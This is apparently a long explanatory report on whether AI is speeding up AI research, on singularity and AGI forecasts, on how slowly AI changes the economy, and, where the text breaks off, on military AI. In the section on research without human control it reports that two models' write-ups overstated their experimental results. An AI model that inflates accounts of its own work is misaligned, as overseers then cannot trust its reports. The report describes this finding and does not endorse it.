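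Together, these results make it likely that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, probably by less than a factor of two after excluding gains from catching up and extra spending. It is much less clear whether the whole industry has sped up in the same way.

### Research without a human in charge

Company records can't easily separate what agents do from what their users do. Controlled tests can, and agents do worse in them.

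*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Neither could, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores are poor evidence that they could have invented it.

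*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents on two open-ended research questions that human researchers had investigated but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. According to the post *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, such case studies are worth doing because most benchmarks of AI research use narrow tasks with easily checked answers, and success on those has encouraged people to think that recursive self-improvement is close. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that an agent can finish all the engineering and still produce research that experts won't accept.

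Chan and colleagues, however, cite work in which AI systems found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety, and other work in which they sometimes predicted more accurately which research ideas would succeed. These successes involved questions that someone had already defined. Similarly, Infobae reports that some OpenAI researchers thought agents lacked "research taste" and produced low-quality work that needed close review.

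The tests are consistent with METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has sped up. Anthropic's employees told METR that the gain came mainly from AI assisting people, while Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues tested agents without human help. An agent can greatly help someone who already has a promising idea, even if it could never have thought of the idea itself. The tests may also understate what the companies can do, because the companies' newest internal models are stronger than the public ones and they can spend far more on agents than an outside evaluator can. At OpenAI, a heavy user's agents cost $23,000 a day in October at customer prices.

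Many of the people Field and colleagues interviewed expected three stages, in which AI tools first speed up researchers, then handle parts of a project under human direction, and finally complete whole research cycles alone. Judging by the evidence from 2026, the leading companies are in the second stage for many engineering tasks but still in the first for choosing what to study.

### When the speed-up would sustain itself

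An intelligence explosion requires each improvement in AI to speed up the next by enough to outweigh diminishing returns, without relying on more staff or chips. A single doubling of the pace of AI research does not meet that condition.

The standard research model can put a number on "enough". Let u be the uplift, meaning how many times more research a team does with AI than without it. With staff and compute fixed, the growth rate of AI efficiency, A, is proportional to

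u^λ A^(−β).

When A doubles, the second term falls by a factor of 2^β. The growth rate rises only if u has meanwhile grown by a factor of more than 2^(β/λ), or 2^(1/r). If r is 1.39, the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, u has to grow by a factor of more than about 1.65 each time A doubles for the growth rate to rise.

Automating coding can't keep raising the uplift, u, for long. Suppose coding takes up 40% of research work and AI learns to do all of it instantly. People still have to do the other 60%, so u rises to 1/0.6, or 1.67, just enough for one doubling. By the next doubling, no coding is left to automate, so u stays at 1.67 while ideas keep getting harder to find. Growth then starts to slow again, even if AI is writing 100% of the code.

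To keep the acceleration going under these assumptions, AI has to take over at least 39% of the remaining human work each time A doubles:

| Doublings of A | Uplift needed | Share of all research work automated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 39% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 63% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 78% |
| 4 | 7.4 | 86% |

The later steps involve the work that agents are worst at. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks that go into AI research and rated how far current systems automate each one. The tasks fall into six groups, which OpenAI describes as deciding, designing, building (which includes coding), running, analysing and communicating. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

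Anthropic's figures allow a rough comparison with the first row. If AI completed 26% of the work in August without taking any human time, u was 1/0.74, or about 1.35. In March, when the share was 1%, u was 1.01. The uplift from fully delegated work grew by a factor of 1.34 in those five months. Efficiency has recently doubled about every four and a half months, so the factor needed to reach the threshold was at least 1.65, and more if Anthropic is now progressing at twice its old pace. On this measure, the company was below the threshold in August. But the calculation leaves out AI's help with the other 74% of the work, which employees say accounts for most of the gain.

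Chan and colleagues reach a similar judgment, citing *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by Cunningham and colleagues. They conclude that automating AI research has not raised productivity enough for an intelligence explosion, but that gains from newer systems are probably getting close. Cunningham and colleagues published in July, before Anthropic had finished training the two newest models in METR's study.

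METR saw no sign that a shortage of new algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments would stop progress at Anthropic within a year. It was not confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. Because Anthropic's stock of chips is still growing, the finding doesn't settle whether AI could keep speeding up research with a fixed stock, which is what a software-driven explosion requires.

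Where new ideas come from may be a better guide to the later rows of the table than the amount of code. When OpenAI asked its researchers about GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, they credited people with every core idea. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring gave the same answer for GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November. But pre-training researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, had developed some of their ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

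## How good are the forecasts of when it will happen?

Forecasters have been predicting dates for singularities since at least 1960. Some of those dates have passed, including one specified to the day, and newer forecasts about AI can already be partly checked.

### Doomsday on a Friday

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They fitted a curve to them, in which N is the number of people and t is the date in years:

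N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N becomes infinite at t = 2026.87, which is Friday, 13 November 2026. The proposed mechanism is that people can communicate, so they form a coalition against nature, and a bigger coalition copes better with hazards and grows at a faster percentage rate. This is the equation dA/dt = kA^p again, with p about 2.01.

The table compares the curve with the United Nations' population estimates.

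| Middle of year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.8 |

For more than thirty years the forecast looked too low. Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still above the forecast in 1994, though the formula above gives a figure close to the actual population for that year. The formula gives about 480 billion people for the middle of 2026.

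The growth rate fell below the curve's rate around 1975, almost two decades before the total fell below the curve, so it was an earlier sign that the forecast was failing. On the curve, annual growth is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so it should have risen from 1.5% in 1960 to 15.5% in 2020. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the late 1960s and had fallen to about 1% by 2020.

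The forecast failed because people had fewer children, which the model couldn't represent because it made growth depend only on the size of the population. *End of the world in 2026?* instead attributes the failure to the lack of any limit on resources in the model, but food didn't run out. Von Foerster and his co-authors knew that families of just over two children would stop the growth, but they expected this to require deliberate control, such as heavy taxes on larger families. In most countries, birth rates fell without such control.

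They gave a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, assuming that the equation is right. Even the latest date in that range gives about 15 billion people for 2020. According to the same blog post, a curve reaching infinity around 2100 also fits the old data reasonably well. They had been reassured by a calculation that Napoleon could have predicted their date to within 30 years, but this showed only that the curve fitted past data.

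### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The best-known predictions about machines are harder to mark because success is harder to recognise.

| Forecaster | Predicted event | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | A machine that far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity | More likely than not by 2000 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1988 | Human-level AI | 2010 | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
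| Kurzweil | Human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil | AI that exceeds all human intelligence combined | Around 2045 | Open |

Good's failed forecast counts only slightly against him, because "more probable than not" can mean a probability of 55%. In the 26 years since his deadline, still nobody has built the machine he predicted.

In 1993, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. It did not come before 2005. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, kept the same dates but described creatures that surpass people "in every intellectual and creative dimension", a much harder standard to meet than proving famous theorems. An AI could satisfy the looser 1993 wording by 2030 without meeting the 2010 standard.

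Kurzweil's 2029 date is the easiest to check, because in 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by then a computer would pass a strict Turing test, in which judges try to tell a computer from a person by conversation. He has no comparable test for his 2045 date. According to Wikipedia's *Technological singularity*, he reasons that computing power will keep growing exponentially until it exceeds that of human brains, and that superhuman AI will appear at about the same time.

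Moravec also compared computers with brains. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), he revised his date in 1999 from 2010 to 2040. The event was 22 years away when he made his first forecast in 1988, and 41 years away when he revised it. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a cofounder of DeepMind, used the same approach and expected AGI in the late 2020s. The method evidently leaves a lot of room for judgment about how much computing a mind needs and whether that much computing is enough to produce one.

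### Extending METR's trend

Forecasters now rely more on what AI systems can do than on the speed of their hardware. Their favourite measure is METR's time horizon, although it isn't a measure of intelligence. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times skilled contractors on each task, then has an AI agent attempt it six times. METR then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which that predicted chance is 50%.

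An agent with a two-hour horizon may always succeed at some two-hour tasks and always fail at others. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it completed about a third on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt and had mixed results on the rest. All the tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check, and most involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity.

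The 131-day doubling time that Tadepalli used applies only from 2023 on. Over the whole record, which starts in 2019, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives about 196 days. METR also tried a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date, but an exponential fitted the results up to March 2025 much better. Because no slowdown has appeared yet, METR rejects curves that level off. It also warns that small differences in the early data would move the predicted ceiling enormously, a weakness the population data of 1960 shared.

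The test also has few tasks long enough for the newest models. In March 2026 METR examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer.

The next table shows when the horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours, counting from March 2026.

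| Horizon in March 2026 | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| 55 hours | October 2026 | January 2027 |
| 16 hours | June 2027 | January 2028 |
| 8.5 hours | September 2027 | July 2028 |

The dates differ by 21 months even if the trend continues perfectly. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI systems complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, at the late end of this range. Reaching a one-month horizon would mean a 50% success rate on tidy tasks of that length, and it wouldn't show that progress had become self-reinforcing.

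People who know the trend well still misjudge it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster recalls predicting a best horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and 24 hours as the median. Within months, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and the estimate for Mythos Preview then passed the forecaster's 20th percentile with most of the year left.

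### AI 2027 and its revisions

The most influential recent forecast to give specific dates is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors tell a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research at a fictional company during 2027 and superintelligence soon follows.

Adding detail makes a forecast easier to check but less likely to come true. If a forecast has ten independent details and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland acknowledges this trade-off and argues that specific hypotheses are useful even when each one is unlikely.

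The forecasters behind AI 2027 were never confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes newspapers for comparing the old most likely year with new medians and reporting a long delay. The median is the date by which a forecast gives a 50% chance of arrival, and it can fall well after the most likely year if the forecast has a long tail of later dates. The table gives the forecasters' medians for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

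| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half reported in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Revising forecasts in both directions as evidence arrives is good practice. But Kokotajlo's median moved by more than forty years between 2018 and the end of 2022, so a reader should treat any single entry as far more uncertain than the recent changes suggest.

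Part of the April revision came from judgment. The forecasters track a milestone they call Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo had thought this required a three-year horizon at 80% reliability, but he lowered the requirement to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, that change brings the milestone forward by about six months.

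In its mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project called the weaknesses of this method "huge", because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. It now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo puts uplift at 2, expects the part above 1 to double every five months, and thinks an uplift of 20 would be enough. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. If uplift is really 1.2, the top of the range that METR found in one study, the same calculation gives a date almost a year later.

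Kokotajlo is encouraged that forecasts based on uplift, time horizons and company revenue gave similar dates. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs for all the forecasts, and they admit they may have subconsciously leaned toward their existing views.

They have also graded their scenario, and estimate that events are moving at 70–90% of its pace. At 75%, Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Beijing does not seem to have merged its AI projects as they predicted. In the spring, when they estimated the overall pace at 65%, Second Thoughts objected that the speed-up of AI research had reached only 17% of what they predicted. They explain this partly by saying that they had overestimated the speed-up at the start. It is still the most damaging miss, because in their scenario the speed-up turns fast progress into an intelligence explosion.

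Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* finds that Kokotajlo's 2021 essay on the years to 2026 was right about nearly everything. The essay predicted that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, about three years later than it did, and wrongly predicted a rise in AI propaganda. This record is a good reason to read his next forecast, but people noticed the essay because it turned out well, and they don't review the forgotten essays that did worse.

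### What surveys ask

Surveying many experts avoids relying on one person's judgment, but the answers depend heavily on the question. Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be about the same, but they are 69 years apart.

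The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports wave 8 of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly polls AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting events). The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined AGI much more exactly, as a commercially available system that does at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, for at most five times the cost.

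The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave 2047. The expert dates leave out the 20% chance of no AGI this century. Once that is included, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is around 2057 if the years between the published points are equally likely.

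Another question was closer to a forecast of a singularity. The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Experts gave level 10 an 11% chance and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. Both groups thought level 8, comparable to electricity, was most likely.

The panel's short-term forecasts went out of date before the survey closed. Experts expected the best 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but on 8 May METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview. The median expert also expected it to reach only eight hours by 2030, which implies that each doubling after 2026 would take more than two years, compared with four to seven months at METR's measured rates. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but the record up to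 May showed no sign of one.

An earlier wave had a wording problem. The institute asked respondents what percentage of panelists would eventually choose "rapid" as the best description of progress by 2030, and then presented the average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. But if every respondent were certain that 23 out of 100 panelists would choose "rapid", the chance of "rapid" being the most popular answer could be close to zero.

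### Twenty-five researchers

Surveys give dates but usually little of the reasoning behind them. Field and colleagues interviewed researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025 and published their study in March 2026. They found participants through conference workshops, personal recommendations and papers on self-improvement. Of the 182 people they invited, 25 agreed, including seven from leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics.

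Twenty of the 25 participants ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. They disagreed about how close the field is to a workable method. Most company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected to need conceptual breakthroughs. In 16 interviews, participants gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, most often a shortage of compute. Fifteen participants distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having the ideas to be harder to automate.

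Each camp had an explanation for the other's views. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, and a doctoral student said that raising the subject could make someone look like "a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that companies depend on investors and have reason to exaggerate. The interviews can't show which bias is larger, though company staff did have earlier access to new models.

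The study is more useful as a list of reasons than as a poll. People who think self-improvement is nonsense were probably less likely to accept an invitation to discuss it, and ten of the 25 participants came through personal networks. The counts also depend on how the researchers sorted the answers. In the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies to increasingly reserve such models for internal use, but in the analysis only half did.

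### Keeping score

No singularity has happened, so forecasters can only build a track record on smaller questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* checks predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Many of them were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Value when they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
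|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

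The forecasters predicted most of the test scores well but did badly on revenue and public opinion, which is a reason for caution about predicting social upheaval from test scores. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so a good record over one year is little help in deciding whose long-range date to trust.

Forecasts stated as probabilities can be scored, even though they are never simply right or wrong. A common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and averages the squares. The same 421 people gave median chances of 60%, 65% and 30% that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for cybersecurity, model autonomy and weapons, including biological ones. OpenAI raised all three. Those medians score 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone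 would get by answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone, but hundreds would show whether events given a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time.

Experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. It happened in 2026. They correctly judged it more likely than not, but it happened 14 years before the deadline, which suggests that they underestimated the pace of AI in mathematics.

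A date for the singularity deserves more weight if its author explains what would cause the event, defines it clearly enough that opponents could agree it had happened, gives a probability, and has a record of well-calibrated forecasts on nearer questions. Von Foerster and his co-authors gave a cause, an unmistakable event and a margin of error, but their explanation ignored people's choices about having children. Kurzweil gives a cause for his 2045 date but no agreed test of whether the singularity has happened. The AI Futures Project explains its causes, gives probabilities and publishes its misses. Its dates are the best supported of those discussed here, although its record covers only a few years.

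Anthropic's prediction that AGI will arrive by early 2027 can be checked much sooner. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that the company's statements leave unclear how likely it thinks this is, since "we expect" suggests more than 50% and other passages suggest less. The author expects the prediction to have clearly failed by mid-2027. The author instead predicts systems that perhaps double the speed of research engineering and usually complete tasks that would take a skilled engineer new to them a full day.

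## How quickly would a jump in AI ability change the outside world?

Forecasts of AGI mostly concern what a system could do once it is trained. How soon it would change hospitals, factories or armies is a separate question. A forecaster could correctly predict the month AGI arrives and still misjudge the timing of its effects by decades.

### A century in a decade

The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, both of Forethought, argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

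MacAskill and Moorhouse start their argument with the size of the AI workforce. When they wrote, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends let companies run 25 times as many equally able AI workers as the year before. Human research effort grows about 4% a year, so MacAskill and Moorhouse say that the AI workforce is growing 600 times faster (2,400% divided by 4%). Measured by doubling time, it is growing about 82 times faster, since AI research effort doubles about every two and a half months and human effort about every 18 years.

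This growth adds little to total research effort while AI does only a small part of the world's research. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers combined, it soon makes up nearly all of the total. Using a model with the same kinds of diminishing returns as Jones's, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort must grow at least 600-fold over ten years to produce a century of progress. They round this up to 1,000-fold, then raise it to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and AI doesn't accelerate its own software, but research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches people.

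That is 1,000 times more than they need, but the surplus helps only if extra thinking can make up for missing equipment. The tenfold allowance is based on the assumption that it can. If it can't, a fixed stock of laboratories would limit progress, as a fixed stock of chips might limit AI research.

They reply that AI researchers could put enormous effort into designing each experiment, replace some experiments with simulations and find new results in old data. They add that overall progress is an average, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while drug development lagged. The argument about averages works better for knowledge than for products. A new aircraft needs engines, materials and electronics, and it can't fly until the slowest of them is ready.

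MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine the century after 1925 happening ten times faster, with the Manhattan Project taking three months from its launch to the bombing of Hiroshima. But most of the project's money went into building and running plants to make uranium and plutonium, and physicists who thought faster could not have built those plants in weeks. The thought experiment works better as a warning about politics, because in it the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and the people handling it think no faster than they did in 1962.

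### The case for decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to be as important as electricity and to spread about as slowly. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, divides the process into four stages. Invention produces new AI methods, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the product's spread through society, which may require new kinds of organisation and new laws.

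Electricity did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor brought factory owners little benefit. Much larger gains came when they rearranged whole factories around production lines, which also meant changing how they hired, trained and managed workers.

Safety can slow the earlier stages too. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also learn from experience, but developing them took more than two decades because a car that is still learning can kill someone. Developers could put more cars on the road only after the existing ones had proved safe enough.

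Reliability has also improved more slowly than ability. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, reports that the accuracy of leading companies' agents rose dramatically over about two years while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. A firm can safely hand over the tasks an agent always gets right, but if its failures are unpredictable, a person has to check all its work.

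Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay hardly mentioned recursive self-improvement. In September 2025, they argued in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. In a footnote, they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. In his 2026 talk, Narayanan said the framework holds unless there is a future discontinuity.

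That is a large exception in an argument about the singularity, but Narayanan gives a good reason to think that even self-improving AI would face delays. New medical treatments often need clinical trials that involve thousands of people and last 10 to 15 years. A better drug might need a smaller trial, but doctors would still have to wait to see whether patients lived longer.

The comparison with electricity is weaker for office work, because a sufficiently capable AI could help to reorganise the firm that adopts it, which an electric motor couldn't do for a factory. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, an interview for Persuasion, the interviewer Yascha Mounk suggested that new companies might be built around AI from the start. They would have no old habits to change, though they would still need customers, permits and someone to take legal responsibility.

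Narayanan and Kapoor also say their view is partly a prescription. They want people to remain in control of AI and regulators to restrict its riskiest uses. Slow diffusion therefore depends partly on choices, and a government that feared losing a war might choose to adopt AI faster.

### More code, slightly more software

Programming is a good early test because programmers adopted AI sooner than almost anyone else. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when AI tools were less widespread.

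The table shows estimated output after developers adopt three kinds of tool: tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
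| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at each step toward a product customers can use. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work people still do, such as reviewing changes and managing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows it, so extra code is a very poor substitute for a reviewer's time. With equal weights on the two, the formula used earlier for compute and research labour implies that even unlimited code would raise output by at most 26% (a factor of 2^(1/3)) unless people did more of the other work or AI took it over.

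Narayanan's description of office work leads to a similar figure. He divides it into deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering the result, with about a third of the effort in each. If AI made the middle third instantaneous and nothing else changed, a worker would finish about 1.5 times as much work.

The supply of software can grow without people using more of it. Demirer and colleagues found that new apps had become more common since mid-2025, especially in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four marketplaces studied. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find the good ones.

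The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which could be where AI helps most. Counting releases also misses any increase in how much each release contains. Even so, the gap between 17.3 and 1.3 is a strong reason not to use lines of code to measure AI's effect on the world.

### Productivity and use at work

Measured US productivity is growing somewhat faster than it did in the 2010s. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports preliminary government figures for American businesses outside farming. Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in that single quarter, and was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. In manufacturing, the annual rate for the quarter was only 0.3%. Across all businesses outside farming, output per hour has grown 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. AI can't explain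 all of that difference, because the faster period began three years before ChatGPT.

A century of growth at 2.2% a year would multiply output per hour by about 8.8. To fit that into a decade, productivity would have to rise about 24% a year. No growth rate in the figures is close to that. This doesn't refute MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast, because it begins when AI matches human researchers collectively, which hasn't happened yet.

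The figures count against the idea that highly capable AI must quickly transform the economy. In Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, the economist Noah Smith argued in July 2026 that AGI had already arrived but people were still living much the same lives. He noted that AI was solving famous mathematical problems, while slightly more Americans drove long-distance trucks than a decade earlier.

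Many people who use AI use it only occasionally. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a study which found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. The share of hours is a better guide to how much work AI could have changed. Even people who use AI may ignore its best features. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day, according to AI as Normal Technology. These figures date from before 2026, so use may be heavier now.

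### Steps that software can't skip

Even a firm that used AI for everything would have to wait for experiments, factories and materials. Some experiments can't be hurried, because cells take time to grow and metal parts take time to wear out. Factories need land, machines and power connections. Specialised materials may come from a few suppliers who need years to expand. Chan and colleagues accept that experiments, supply chains and regulation might prevent even generally superhuman AI from speeding up technology much.

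MacAskill and Moorhouse think robots could eventually remove many of these limits by building factories, power stations and more robots. They call this an industrial explosion, and think industrial output could then double every few years or even every few months. They expect it to start relatively gradually because people would have to build the first capable robots.

Their own example of a fast-growing industry suggests some caution. Installed solar power has grown more than 100,000-fold since 1976, which is about 17 doublings, or one roughly every three years. That is exceptional for a manufactured product, but it matches only the slow end of their range. Robots that replaced human labour might do better, but no industry has yet shown that they can.

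Cyber operations need few of these steps. An attacker can find a flaw, write a program to exploit it and use it against thousands of computers without building anything physical. In a May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. The delays that they expect to slow economic change therefore offer little protection against misuse.

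Chan and colleagues think attack and defence in cyberspace could both move at the speed of AI, which is plausible for finding flaws and writing repairs. But a hospital still has to install the repair, perhaps on equipment it can't switch off, so defenders may depend on slow organisations more than attackers do. The mismatch is worse in biology, where a virus spreads by itself while people have to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and inject patients one at a time.

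### A drone update and a new munition

Armed forces depend on both kinds of progress. Suppose an enemy deploys decoys that a drone's software mistakes for tanks. Engineers collect pictures of the decoys, label them, retrain the software and test it on pictures it hasn't seen. They fly a few drones to check the result, and a commander approves the update. Copying the update to 10,000 drones takes little more work than copying it to ten.

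A new munition also needs a design, tests and approval, but then factories have to produce it in quantity. The next table uses invented durations and assumes, for simplicity, that each step starts when the one before it ends.

| Step | Drone software update | New munition |
|---|---|---|
| Design and programming | 12 days | 2 years |
| Physical tests | 4 days | 2 years |
| Approval | 3 days | 1 year |
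| Building and equipping factories | None | 3 years |
| Delivery in quantity | 1 day | 1 year |
| Total | 20 days | 9 years |
| Total if AI makes design instantaneous | 8 days | 7 years |

In this example, AI makes the update two and a half times as fast but the munition only about 1.3 times as fast. A government at war could shorten the approvals and build factories while engineers were still testing the design. It would then risk equipping the factories to make a weapon that didn't work.

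The American effort to make more 155-millimetre artillery shells after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 shows how slowly production can grow even when the design is decades old. The US Army was buying about 14,000 shells a month and aimed for 100,000 a month by late 2025. By mid-2025, production had reached only about 40,000. The country needed more explosives and new production lines for the metal bodies, and it had not made its own TNT since the 1980s. Better ideas might have helped with planning, but increasing production did not require a new invention. Complex aircraft take longer still. Lockheed Martin won the contract to develop the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the US Marine Corps declared its first squadron ready for combat in 2015.

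A sudden advance in AI would probably improve an army's existing weapons before it gave the army many new ones. Even some of those improvements would have to wait for new hardware. A drone, for example, may need a better camera to distinguish a decoy from a tank at long range, or a more powerful processor to run a better model.

Designers could avoid some of the delay by choosing weapons that are easy to make, such as small drones built from commercial parts. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar, and that someone could perhaps build them quickly and in secret. But the small space they would fill doesn't mean they could be made quickly. At ten million a year, eight billion drones would take 800 years. If production started at that level and doubled every year, the total would pass eight billion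 in the tenth year.

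## What does military AI do today, and does it depend on a singularity?

Military software already finds targets, steers drones and sometimes chooses what to hit. Each of these jobs is narrow, and engineers had automated some of them by the early 1990s, when Vinge wrote his essay on the singularity.

### From detection to strike

Suppose an army is using drones to hunt for tanks. Software can help at every step of the attack:

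1. Cameras, radars and radio receivers collect more data than people can watch, so software picks out objects that might be military equipment. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System does this by combining data from different sensors, according to its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.
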